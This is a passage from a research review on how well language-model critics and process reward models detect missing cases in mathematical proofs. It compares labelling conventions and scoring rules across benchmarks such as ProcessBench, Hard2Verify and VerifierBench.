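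There is little evidence about where critics point in practice. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six language models to locate the first error in 1,002 wrong student solutions to grade-school problems. The models tended to point slightly before the labelled step when the error involved a missing or extra variable, but much later when the student had misunderstood the question. This is only a hint that critics may mark the place where an omitted item should have appeared, because the first category also includes extra variables and a missing variable is different from a missing case.

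The same experiments show that finding the exact step is difficult in general. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, named the right step in 54% of the student solutions, and in 64% when it also had a correct solution for comparison.

### The right omission at the wrong step

Suppose the official label for the running example is step 4. The table shows how five possible critics would score under three common methods, assuming each critic also marks every step after its first error as wrong.

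| What the critic reports | Names the labelled step? | Steps judged correctly | Rejects the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 3k is missing, at step 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| n = 3k is missing, at step 3 | No | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| n = 3k is missing, at step 1 | No | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| A mistaken complaint about notation, at step 4 | Yes | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| No error | No | 3 of 4 | No |

ProcessBench uses the method in the second column. A critic that explains the omission correctly but points to step 3 gets the same credit as one that finds no error, while a critic with a mistaken complaint about step 4 gets full credit. Scoring each step separately does not solve the problem, because the critic that finds the omission but marks step 1 as the error gets fewer steps right than the critic that finds no error.

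This can greatly change a critic's overall score. For example, a critic might review 100 sound solutions and 100 that each lack a case. It accepts 90 of the sound ones and identifies the missing case in 80 of the others, but points to the labelled step in only 40. Its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / 1.3, or about 55%. If every correctly identified omission counted, the score would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 / 1.7, or about 85%.

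A scoring rule can give partial credit for a near miss. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, train critics on flawed solutions with the reward

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · V,

where R_c is the share of correct steps that the critic marks correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. On the running example, reporting the omission at step 4 earns 1. Reporting it at step 3 earns 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3, or about 0.77, and reporting it at step 1 earns 0.3. Finding no error earns nothing. The mistaken complaint about step 4 still earns the full reward, because the formula ignores the critic's explanation.

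Critics can also lose credit when they are trained on one labelling convention and tested on another. The LeanPRM training labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof in ordinary prose and in Lean's formal language. After a second model screens out syntax failures, the first step that fails Lean's check is labelled the first error. A true but unjustified step can therefore count as an error, though it might not under ProcessBench's convention.

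Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained one small critic on these labels and another on PRM800K. The Lean-trained critic scored 9.7 points higher on Hard2Verify but 8.1 points lower on ProcessBench. They suspect most of the ProcessBench gap comes from the difference in conventions. In a longer training run, the number of ProcessBench solutions where the critic objected before the labelled step rose from 158 to 379. This fits their explanation, but they have not checked whether those early objections were reasonable, and the training data changed during the run.

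The ProcessBench labelling procedure may have removed some solutions with omissions. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of up to five, gave it the same label, and they discarded about 30% of solutions under this rule. A missing case could easily split the vote, because annotators can defend more than one step as the first error. Among the solutions that remained, annotators agreed less readily on the flawed ones. In the Omni-MATH subset, the first three annotators agreed on 80% of the correct solutions and 48% of the flawed ones.

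Zheng and colleagues also discarded solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no wrong step. This can happen when the reasoning overlooks one of the problem's solutions. Such cases made up less than 1% of the total, and in some of them the annotators may have missed an ordinary mistake. It is unknown how many omissions the two filters removed.

### Labels from sampled continuations

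Many developers of PRMs use the cheaper labels that come from sampled continuations. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method and its weaknesses. They started with about 500,000 problems with known answers and had models write six to eight solutions to each. A model then continued each solution eight times from every step. A "hard" label counts the step as correct if at least one of the eight continuations reaches the known answer. A "soft" label is the fraction of the eight that reach it.

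If q is the probability that a continuation from a given step reaches the right answer, the soft label is an estimate of q, and the hard label is "correct" with probability

1 − (1 − q)⁸.

Applying this to the running example requires turning the proof into a question with a final answer: is n² − 1 divisible by 3 for every integer n? The right answer is no. After step 3, a continuation can still try n = 3k, find the counterexample and answer no. If each of eight continuations has a one-in-five chance of doing so, step 3 is labelled "correct" with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Step 4 gives the wrong final answer, yes, so it is labelled "incorrect". The first-error label therefore usually falls on step 4, where OpenAI's labellers would also have put it.

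But the label's position depends on the model that writes the continuations. If only one continuation in twenty covers the case n = 3k, the chance that step 3 counts as correct falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. About two times in three, then, the method marks a correct step as wrong because the model missed the same case as the writer. With a stronger model, the same step would be marked correct.

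The twin is a worse problem. The question is now whether n³ − n is divisible by 3 for every integer n, and step 4 correctly answers yes. A continuation succeeds if it answers yes, even if it omits the case n = 3k, so the final step is always labeled correct and the earlier ones nearly always are. Training a PRM on such labels doesn't teach it to give the twin a low score at any step.

One attempt to define step correctness formally has the same consequence. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work relied on an informal notion, and proposes that a step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. Under this definition, a solution with the right final answer has no incorrect steps, so the twin's label is −1.

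Zhang and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing a PRM from a value model. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, which is what continuation labels measure. When a case is missing, that chance can stay high until the writer closes the argument, and it stays high even then if the answer happens to be right.

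Their experiments show how much this matters for errors in general. They trained PRMs on three kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench:

| Source of the labels | Labelled solutions | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5% |
| Human labellers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5% |

The gap is wider on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step, which are this research's closest match to the twin. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on two public datasets. Averaged over the four subsets, the version trained on human labels from PRM800K located the faulty step in 38.2% of these solutions, compared with 3.8% for the version trained on continuation labels from Math-Shepherd. The 521 solutions contain errors of every kind, so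 these figures do not show how either model handles a missing case.

Zhang and colleagues filtered their training data, keeping a solution only if the continuation labels and a judging model agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. The PRM trained on this smaller set performed about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

This filter would not help with the twin, though, because the continuation labels mark no error in it. If the judge also finds none, the twin stays in the training data as a sound solution. If the judge flags the missing case, the two methods disagree and the filter removes the twin. Either way, the PRM never trains on it as a flawed argument.

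### A benchmark with a written rule

Hard2Verify, a benchmark that Pandit and colleagues released in October 2025, has an explicit rule for missing cases. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, and 78.5% of the solutions answer open-ended questions. Grading all 1,860 steps took 52 annotators over 500 hours, including three rounds of review after the first grading. They marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were sound and 158 were flawed.

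The rule has two parts:

- If the main proof misses a case, annotators mark its last step as incorrect. The guidelines explain that the fault concerns text that is not in the solution, so there is no concrete step to mark.
- If the derivation of an intermediate result misses a case, annotators mark the step that states the result, along with every later step that depends on it.

The guidelines illustrate the second part with a proof about all real numbers that has one case for positive numbers and another for negative numbers. In the positive case, the writer proves the claim only for positive integers. Annotators should mark the step that concludes this case, because the writer has not proved the claim for positive numbers that are not integers.

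This example also lacks a top-level case for zero, which is neither positive nor negative, though the guidelines do not mention this. Under the first part of the rule, that omission belongs to the last step, but the first-error label records only the earlier fault. A critic that reported the missing zero case at the last step would be right about the mathematics but would get no credit for locating the first error. The label would move to the last step only after someone repaired the positive case. Labels that cover the whole argument could record both faults.

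A real example is the proof that the critic Seed-OSS-36B accepted even though it covered only odd values of an integer m. The problem, A1 on the 2024 shortlist, asks for all real numbers α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. Claude Sonnet 4 had to rule out every other number, and wrote α = m + β, with m an integer and β between 0 and 1. It treated odd m with β at least 2/3. The annotators objected that it had left out even m with β below 1/3.

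The missing branch is easy. Let m be even, and let n be the smallest integer for which nβ ≥ 1. The m's contribute mn(n + 1)/2 to the sum, which is a multiple of n because m is even. The remaining terms, ⌊β⌋ to ⌊nβ⌋, are all 0 except the last, which is 1. The sum is therefore one more than a multiple of n, and since n is at least 2, it is not a multiple of n. Like the twin, the solution omits a case in which the claim is true.

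The annotators still marked the step incorrect. They also criticized how it applied a theorem about how multiples of a number are distributed, so the "incorrect" label covers two separate faults. A critic's rejection of this step would not, by itself, show that the critic had noticed the missing branch.

The critic Seed-OSS-36B made a similar mistake on a 2023 shortlist problem. It accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two polynomials were identical after showing only that they agreed at one point.

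### What the Hard2Verify scores measure

Pandit and colleagues compared two ways of asking 23 models to locate the first error: asking directly for its position, or asking for a verdict on every step. Asking for verdicts raised GPT-5's balanced F1 from 69.7% to 75.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5% to 62.8%, but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2% to 33.6%. Overall, 12 models improved and 11 got worse. They suggest that giving a verdict on every step forces closer inspection, which helps only models already capable of judging the steps.

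We can also calculate from the published figures how often a critic rejected a flawed solution but blamed a different step from the labelled one. With verdicts on every step, GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, and its first "no" matched the label in 107 of them. In the other 41, about a quarter of all flawed solutions, its first "no" was at a different step. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 143 and matched the label in 81, which leaves 62 mismatches. Some of these objections were surely mistaken. In other cases the critic may have identified the right fault and put it at another step, but Pandit and colleagues did not compare the critics' explanations with the annotators'.

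The critics also had to guess the placement rule, which the annotators had in writing. Both prompts define an incorrect step as one with wrong content, an inconsistency or a dependence on an earlier error. Neither prompt mentions missing cases or the rule that a case missing from the main proof counts as an error in the last step.

Weaker critics mostly failed by marking almost every step correct. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, approved 98% of the correct steps and rejected only 14% of the incorrect ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 94% and 79%. In the running example, a critic that approves everything is right about steps 1 to 3 and wrong only about the conclusion.

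The score for individual steps also gives little weight to cases missing from the main proof. Hard2Verify counts every step that depends on an error as incorrect, so a false statement near the beginning can produce a long run of incorrect steps. The average flawed solution has about five incorrect steps, while a solution whose only fault is a case missing from the main proof has one, its last. A critic could therefore miss all such omissions and lose much less on this score than if it missed the same number of early false statements.

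Pandit and colleagues do not break down any of these results by type of error, so Hard2Verify does not yet provide a detection rate for missing cases. The critic models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. In 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested whether four newer models could tell if whole Hard2Verify solutions were sound. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other three were Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The models scored between 81% and 86%, where the score is the plain average of accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy on flawed ones. GPT-5 had reached 90% with a different prompt.

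On ProcessBench, the four newer models had a balanced F1 of 80% to 85%, while o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 88% in the original tests. The newer models are far better at mathematics, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain their lower scores. Differences in prompts and disagreements over labelling conventions seem more plausible causes, though no one has measured their effects separately.

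One proof in the LeanPRM test set shows how a labeling convention can obscure whether a critic detected an omission. The task is to show that the sum of several quadratic functions is zero at two different real numbers. The proof derives an inequality, introduces the letter S for a sum in step 19, then stops without finding the two numbers. LeanPRM labels an unfinished argument incorrect at its last step, so the label goes on step 19, even though the definition there is harmless. The four newer models accepted all nineteen steps, while a small critic trained on LeanPRM's labels rejected step 19. The prompt required a verdict on every step but gave no rule for unfinished proofs, so the four models may have missed the omission, or they may have detected it but found no step to mark wrong.

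## What changes when labels cover the whole argument?

A whole-argument label records all the errors in a solution, including failures that don't belong to any single step. In the running example, an annotator can write that the case n = 3k is missing instead of having to pick a single step number. But annotators have to read further, decide how serious each fault is, and write an explanation that someone must then compare with the critic's.

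### Fatal and recoverable errors

Lingkai Kong and colleagues used labels of this kind in *AdvancedMathBench*, which they released in July 2026. One part of the benchmark has models write proofs for 245 problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. The other part, VerifierBench, has them check 888 model-written proofs, each labeled by experts with doctoral-level mathematical training.

Kong and colleagues rejected labels that stop at the first error because model-written proofs often contain a minor slip before the real failure. An annotator who stops at the slip never records the failure. Their experts instead keep reading and sort what they find into two kinds:

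- A fatal error invalidates the overall argument or prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion. Proving only one direction of an equivalence is an example.
- A recoverable error is a local fault that a minor correction or a little more justification would fix without changing the main strategy. Examples are a notation slip and a small omitted justification.

For each proof, the experts record the step numbers of the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, along with a written comment. They don't have to record anything after the first fatal error, so the labels cover the argument only up to that step.

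In one published example, the task is to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the smallest perimeter. The proof shows that a curve with the smallest perimeter must have constant curvature and so must be a circle, but it never shows that a curve with the smallest perimeter exists. Similar reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive integer, because every integer n above 1 has a larger square and so cannot be the largest. The experts marked a fatal error at step 9, the conclusion, and a recoverable mix-up of sign conventions at step 5. A label for only the first error would have recorded the sign mix-up and left out the missing existence proof.

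The running example and its twin also contain different kinds of error. The missing case is fatal in the proof about n² − 1, where the claim is false. In the proof about n³ − n, one line repairs it, so the error counts as recoverable.

However, the scoring doesn't keep this distinction. VerifierBench counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind, so a critic that accepted the twin would get no credit, even though the annotation guide says recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof.

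Some evidence from physics suggests that the first error is often not the important one. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions and labelled the first false step in each. In 24 of them, the final answer was correct but some step was false. Only two of those 24 had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. Solutions with wrong answers presumably contain more serious errors, so the share with a substantive failure would be higher there.

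### Scoring the reason as well as the verdict

A critic on VerifierBench has to explain its verdict. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then compares the explanation with the experts' labels and gives a mark. For a sound proof, the mark is 1 if the critic accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. For a flawed proof with a fatal error, there are four possible marks:

| Mark | What the critic did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Found the first fatal error and every recoverable error before it, with no material false alarms |
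| 0.75 | Found the first fatal error, but missed a recoverable one or raised a few minor false alarms |
| 0.5 | Rejected the proof without finding the first fatal error, or mostly for wrong reasons |
| 0 | Accepted the proof |

An objection counts as a match only if it names the same step as the experts and gives materially the same reason. Unlike first-error scoring, this doesn't give full credit for naming the right step with the wrong reason, but it can still penalize a correct objection placed at a different step. In the running example, a critic that wrongly complained about notation in step 4 would get half a mark. A critic that correctly reported the missing case but placed it at step 3 would also get half a mark, if the comparing model followed its instructions strictly.

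The next table gives results for five of the eleven models that Kong and colleagues tested, in percent.

| Critic | Sound proofs | Flawed proofs, verdict only | Flawed proofs, verdict and reason | Balanced F1 with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 51.0 |
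| gpt-oss-120b | 95.3 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 47.9 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1 (65.1%) and the best accuracy on flawed proofs (55.8%). Averaged over all eleven models, accuracy on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 points, from about 57% to 45%, when critics were graded on their reasons as well as their verdicts. That drop understates how often the reasons were wrong, because a rejection for the wrong reason still earns half a mark. If the accuracy figures are average marks, then on at least a quarter of the flawed proofs, a typical critic gave the right verdict with reasons that didn't fully match the experts'. All eleven models date from before August 2026, so current critics may do better.

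The model that does the marking, gpt-oss-120b, is one of the weakest critics in the table, but Kong and colleagues found that its marks agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time. Marking only requires it to compare two descriptions, not to find the fault by itself.

Reasons may also be useful in training. *AdvancedMathBench* compares two versions of a critic, one rewarded only for correct verdicts and the other also rewarded for matching the experts' reasons. The second version rejected 72.1% of flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and did slightly better on sound proofs. However, the test set had only 94 proofs, so the two versions differed on only a few.

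### What the error analysis says about incomplete arguments

Kong and colleagues also classified the errors that two models made when writing proofs and those the models overlooked when checking them. One category, "structural errors", covers incomplete arguments, such as a proof that omits a necessary case, and wrong references to earlier steps.

| | GPT-5.5, highest effort | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
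|---|---|---|
| Failed proofs the model wrote | 94 | 177 |
| – with a structural error | 2 (2.1%) | 18 (10.2%) |
| – with an incomplete argument | 1 (1.1%) | 10 (5.6%) |
| Flawed proofs the model accepted | 112 | 251 |
| – with a structural error | 25 (22.3%) | 59 (23.5%) |
| – with an incomplete argument | 14 (12.5%) | 45 (17.9%) |

GPT-5.5 almost never left its own arguments incomplete, yet incomplete arguments made up an eighth of the flawed proofs it accepted. This share doesn't show whether critics miss omissions more often than other errors, because Kong and colleagues don't report how many of the flawed proofs were incomplete. If VerifierBench contained 400 flawed proofs and 50 were incomplete, GPT-5.5 would have accepted 28% of the incomplete ones, the same as its rate for all flawed proofs. If only 20 were incomplete, it would have accepted 70% of them.

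Some omissions also fall outside the category. One example of "Problem Misinterpretation" is a proof that replaces the condition |x| > M with x > M, and so never considers large negative x. The largest category of overlooked errors, "Unjustified Logical Leap", consists of steps that lack adequate proof.

Kong and colleagues may have filtered out the omissions that are hardest to see when they selected proofs. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each candidate proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. If the model accepted a proof every time despite a missing case, they would have dropped it as too easy to judge.

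### An error located in the whole solution

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie and colleagues, October 2026) describes OSVerify, a method in which a "proposer" lists possible errors and a "validator" checks each one. The proposer reads the whole solution first, then splits it into smaller parts for closer reading. One error type it can report is TASK_INCOMPLETE, meaning the solution as a whole fails to do something the problem requires. TASK_INCOMPLETE is a category in a model's instructions, not a label from human annotators.

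The proposer should use TASK_INCOMPLETE when, for example:

- the problem asks for a maximum or minimum, and the solution gives a construction or a bound but doesn't prove that it is the best possible;
- the problem asks for all solutions or an equivalence, and the solution covers only some examples or one direction;
- the solution omits a case or a range of parameters that it needs to be exhaustive;
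- the solution constructs an object but doesn't verify that it has the required properties.

The instructions exclude harmless omissions, including standard lemmas that the writer didn't state and any gap that a reader could fill without changing the answer.

The proposer usually gives the location of an error of omission as "whole solution", because there may be no text to quote. Instead, it must state both what the problem requires and what the solution establishes. For the running example, it could write that the problem concerns all integers but the solution covers only those that leave remainder 1 or 2. The proposer doesn't need to give a step number, so nobody has to decide whether the error belongs to step 1, 3 or 4.

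Nie and colleagues allow the label only when the proposer reads the entire solution. Someone who read only step 2 of the running example would find remainder 2 missing, because it doesn't come up until step 3.

An omission can also have more than one location. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many AI agents for long research proofs, in which a final reviewer looks for omitted cases and other problems that a section-by-section check can miss. The reviewer links each defect to a section or claim, and names both sections when one misuses the other. In the running example, a similar reviewer could name step 1, which introduces the remainders, and step 4, which depends on all of them being covered.

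The validator then classifies each reported error as imaginary, minor or substantial, using a different policy for each test set. Read literally, these policies lead to different verdicts on the twin. The policies for Putnam competition problems and Hard2Verify count a missing detail as minor if a competent reader can readily supply it, so the twin would pass. The policy for FirstProof-Eval, a set of solutions to research-level problems, is generally more lenient about sketchy proofs, and even allows a solution to omit a difficult derivation if it states the claim and gives a coherent route to it. But it counts a required case that the solution never attempts as a substantial omission, so the twin would fail.

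Nie and colleagues don't report how often the proposer used TASK_INCOMPLETE, how often the label was right, or how OSVerify performs without it. Their results cover the whole method and all kinds of error. With gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model and at most 5% of sound solutions wrongly rejected, OSVerify rejected 84.7% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify, compared with 69.2% for a vote among repeated judgements of the whole solution. On FirstProof-Eval, the figures were 58.0% and 35.9%. Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold for these comparisons using the test solutions themselves, which probably makes both methods look somewhat better than they would in practice.

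One of their experiments, on FirstProof-Eval, suggests why naming an omission might help. A model ranked a random flawed solution as more suspect than a random sound one 68% of the time, while the same model ranked a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. Judging a specific complaint seems much easier than judging a whole proof, although the correct answers for the error ranking came from another model, GPT-6 Astra, not human experts.

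### Omissions made to order

Researchers can avoid some of the annotation work by taking sound solutions and damaging them on purpose. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH*, did this to test process reward models. Their benchmark has 2,995 flawed solutions with 20 types of error, and four of these types are kinds of incompleteness:

- breaking a problem into parts but leaving out an important part or condition;
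- gathering relevant facts but leaving out a key definition or principle;
- drawing a conclusion without stating a key condition;
- combining earlier results but leaving out a crucial one.

In one example, a solution to a differential equation never uses the given point to find the constant C, so C is still undetermined at the end.

To make each test case, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o alter a correct solution and list the steps that now contained an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro then removed cases that were implausible or had the wrong type of error. On a 10% sample, its decisions agreed with those of three human annotators 93.3% of the time.

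The labels mark every wrong step, not only the first. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for wrong steps. On the four kinds of incompleteness, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about 74, slightly below its overall score of 75.7. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, averaged about 66, compared with 68.0 overall. Both did worse on steps with redundant content, where o3-mini averaged about 64 and the PRM about 63.

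These results are weak evidence about a proof like the twin. The instructions told GPT-4o to produce a wrong final answer and to name at least one step with an error, so every omission in the benchmark is assigned to a step and visibly affects the answer. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for medical reasoning, comes closer. One of its error types is the deletion of a necessary check, such as asking about allergies before prescribing a drug, which counts as an error even if the conclusion is correct.

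### What the extra information costs

The most obvious drawback of labelling the whole argument is the expert time it takes. Labelling every step in Hard2Verify took Pandit and colleagues about two and a half hours per solution, including review. At that pace, 888 proofs would take nearly 2,300 hours. The experts for VerifierBench also had to examine every proof in full. First-error labels can save reading time, but only when the error comes early. An annotator still has to read to the end if the proof is sound or its only fault is a missing case.

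Disagreement between graders is harder to plan for. Kong and colleagues had annotators flag cases where they were unsure if an error was fatal, but they don't report how often two experts agreed. Other grading studies suggest that graders can differ widely on omissions. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), one problem about graphs requires the assumption that the graph is connected. A human expert gave proofs without this assumption 0.5 out of 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of them 0.9. The same model can also judge the same step differently when its instructions change. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that a human gave 1 point. Under one set of instructions, GPT-5 Mini marked an important inequality as having no clear derivation. Under fuller instructions with a marking rubric, it labeled the same inequality clear and valid, and it gave the proof 7 points in all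 16 attempts.

More detailed labels don't always contain more information. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues asked annotators to record the type of each error and how coherent the solution was. The annotators used two of the error types about three-quarters of the time and nearly always gave the same coherence rating, so the researchers dropped both questions from the main study.

Finally, scoring becomes harder when labels cover the whole argument. Anyone can compare two step numbers, but comparing two explanations takes a person or another model, and the result depends on choices such as whether to give half a mark for a wrong reason. Grading whole proofs out of 7, as mathematics competitions do, restores a single number. However, *RefGrader* (2025) reports that models tend to give too much credit to incomplete outlines. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*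 (2025) found that its automatic grader could penalize one flaw twice, and that in geometry it sometimes ignored missing steps and sometimes penalized them far too heavily. The writer also can't tell from a grade of 5 out of 7 which case is missing.

### The case for keeping first-error labels

A first-error label is often enough for an error of commission. The step number shows where the mistake is, and annotators don't have to agree on how much it matters. For this reason, Yeadon and colleagues chose to label the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the final answer, because they considered responsibility harder to judge reliably.

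Even so, their annotators often disagreed about which step contained the error. In the pilot study, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64% when neighbouring steps counted as a match.

Their definition of an error also excludes most omissions. An omitted proof counts as an error only if the solution goes on to say something false. The running example would get the label 4, because its conclusion is false, and the twin would count as free of errors. This definition is reasonable for a study of false statements, but it makes the labels useless for measuring whether critics notice a missing case in a proof of a true claim.

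Annotators could keep recording the step number of the first false statement and separately note what the argument fails to cover, without a step number. Some instructions for models already separate the two. OSVerify has a TASK_INCOMPLETE category, and *Not All Proofs Are Equal* has a model judge completeness separately from correctness. But the human annotators for VerifierBench and Hard2Verify had to attach each omission to a step.

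## Do critics miss omissions more often than other errors?

In moral reasoning and clinical notes, language models miss omissions far more often than they miss false statements. In mathematics the results are mixed, and very few of the solutions researchers have tested omit a case.

Comparing how often critics miss omissions and other errors requires knowing how many of each they were shown, as well as how many they missed. *AdvancedMathBench* reports only how many omissions critics missed. Most other studies avoid this problem by planting errors in sound reasoning, deleting something in some copies and falsifying something in others. But they usually delete a single line, which can shorten the reasoning without harming it, while leaving out a case is rarely harmless.

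### Moral judgements and clinical notes

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in reasoning about right and wrong. They took 400 social scenarios, each a picture with a short description, and had GPT-4V write step-by-step reasoning that ended in a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some of these chains of reasoning intact and altered the rest in one of three ways:

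- Omission: they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
- Contradiction: they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest.
- Hallucination: they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

Then 800 people each read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models that can read images did the same task. In a further test, Park and colleagues ran the task five times on each of 50 chains per condition.

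| Chain | People who reported an error | Six models, lowest to highest | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% | 28.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% | 100% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50–88% | 95.6% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact chains, so their result for omissions is only 24 points above their false-alarm rate, compared with more than 50 points for the other two error types. Omissions were the hardest type for all six models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

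Repeating the call helps less than one might hope. If every call had an independent 28.4% chance of finding any given omission, five calls would together find 81% of the omissions, but they found 42%. Park and colleagues describe omission detection as unstable, but much of the failure was consistent, since all five calls missed more than half of the omissions.

The test used moral reasoning rather than mathematics, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a moral verdict needs a particular premise. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have found the deleted sentence too obvious to mention. They also treat the models' detection rates as a lower bound, because the rates for omissions depended heavily on the prompt's wording. However, they kept an altered chain only if a model confirmed the intended error, so the omissions hardest for a model to recognize may have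 been left out.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in notes of medical consultations. They paired each complete note with a copy containing one error. In 293 pairs the copy left out a fact established in the transcript, and in 202 it added or altered content. An LLM judge read the transcript with each note, and they measured how often it rated the flawed copy below the complete one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge setups, the results were 79% to 94% for added or altered content and 50% to 63% for omissions.

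These judges had to answer without extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. A second model family that did a little reasoning reached 68% on omissions with the better of two setups, but 96% on the other errors, so most of the gap remained.

The clinical task also differs from checking a proof because the judge can compare the note with a transcript that contains every fact the note could have left out. A critic reading a proof has only the claim, and has to work out which cases it covers.

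### Deleted steps in arithmetic

An early comparison in mathematics found no particular weakness in detecting omissions. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn correct solutions to word problems into wrong ones, each containing a single error. They made 200 solutions for each of nine error types. The "missing step" type covered solutions that left out a necessary step in the reasoning, not ones that left out a case.

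The table gives the share of solutions that models recognized as wrong, averaged over four tasks: detecting an error, locating it, naming its type and correcting it.

| Error type | GPT-4 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Unit conversion error | 98.8% | 53.5% |
| Counting error | 95.5% | 56.9% |
| Contradictory step | 93.4% | 61.7% |
| **Missing step** | **93.5%** | **63.8%** |
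| Wrong formula | 99.5% | 64.5% |
| Value that doesn't match the problem | 98.6% | 64.8% |
| Invented statement | 96.8% | 68.2% |
| Wrong operator | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| All types | 93.7% | 60.5% |

GPT-4 recognized missing steps about as often as errors in general, and the six models together did slightly better on missing steps than on the average error. Ordinary miscalculations were the hardest type to recognize. But the breakdown covers only faulty solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

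Models did much worse when they had to identify the type of error. They correctly labeled missing steps 2.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for errors in general. On one of the two problem sets, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 assigned an error type to solutions with a missing step 348 times, choosing "missing step" 4 times and "calculation error" 132 times. Putting "missing step" first in the list of error types made little difference.

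The way the errors were generated may explain both results. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are left after someone buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 10. A solution that skips the multiplication might read "12 − 10 = 2, so 2 pencils are left." A reader who knows that the answer is 26 will reject this solution without having to notice the missing step, and could fairly call it a calculation error. GPT-4 had to produce wrong solutions, so most of the missing steps presumably changed the answer in this way.

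The models in that study are now outdated. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (October 2026), Madiraju ran a comparison with newer but small models and got very different numbers. Each judge saw worked solutions to 150 grade-school problems and had to say whether the answer followed. One version of each solution was intact, another had a required step deleted, and a third had an invented supporting fact.

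| Judge | Rejected: intact | Rejected: step deleted | Rejected: fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. But the three smaller judges passed solutions with an invented fact just as often, so their results don't show a particular weakness at catching omissions. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, answered only "valid" for 148 of 150 solutions. Only the largest judge treated the two errors differently. It rejected 44 solutions with an invented fact but only 7 with a deleted step, compared with 3 intact ones.

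Madiraju raises the main objection to taking this as evidence that judges can't see omissions. Judges were asked whether the answer follows, not whether the solution shows every step, so a judge can defensibly pass a solution if the rest of the text lets it infer the deleted step. In the pencil example, deleting only the line "3 × 12 = 36" leaves "36 − 10 = 26, so 26 pencils are left." Few teachers would call that invalid. The omission is harmless, and a judge that rejected the solution because of it would arguably be wrong.

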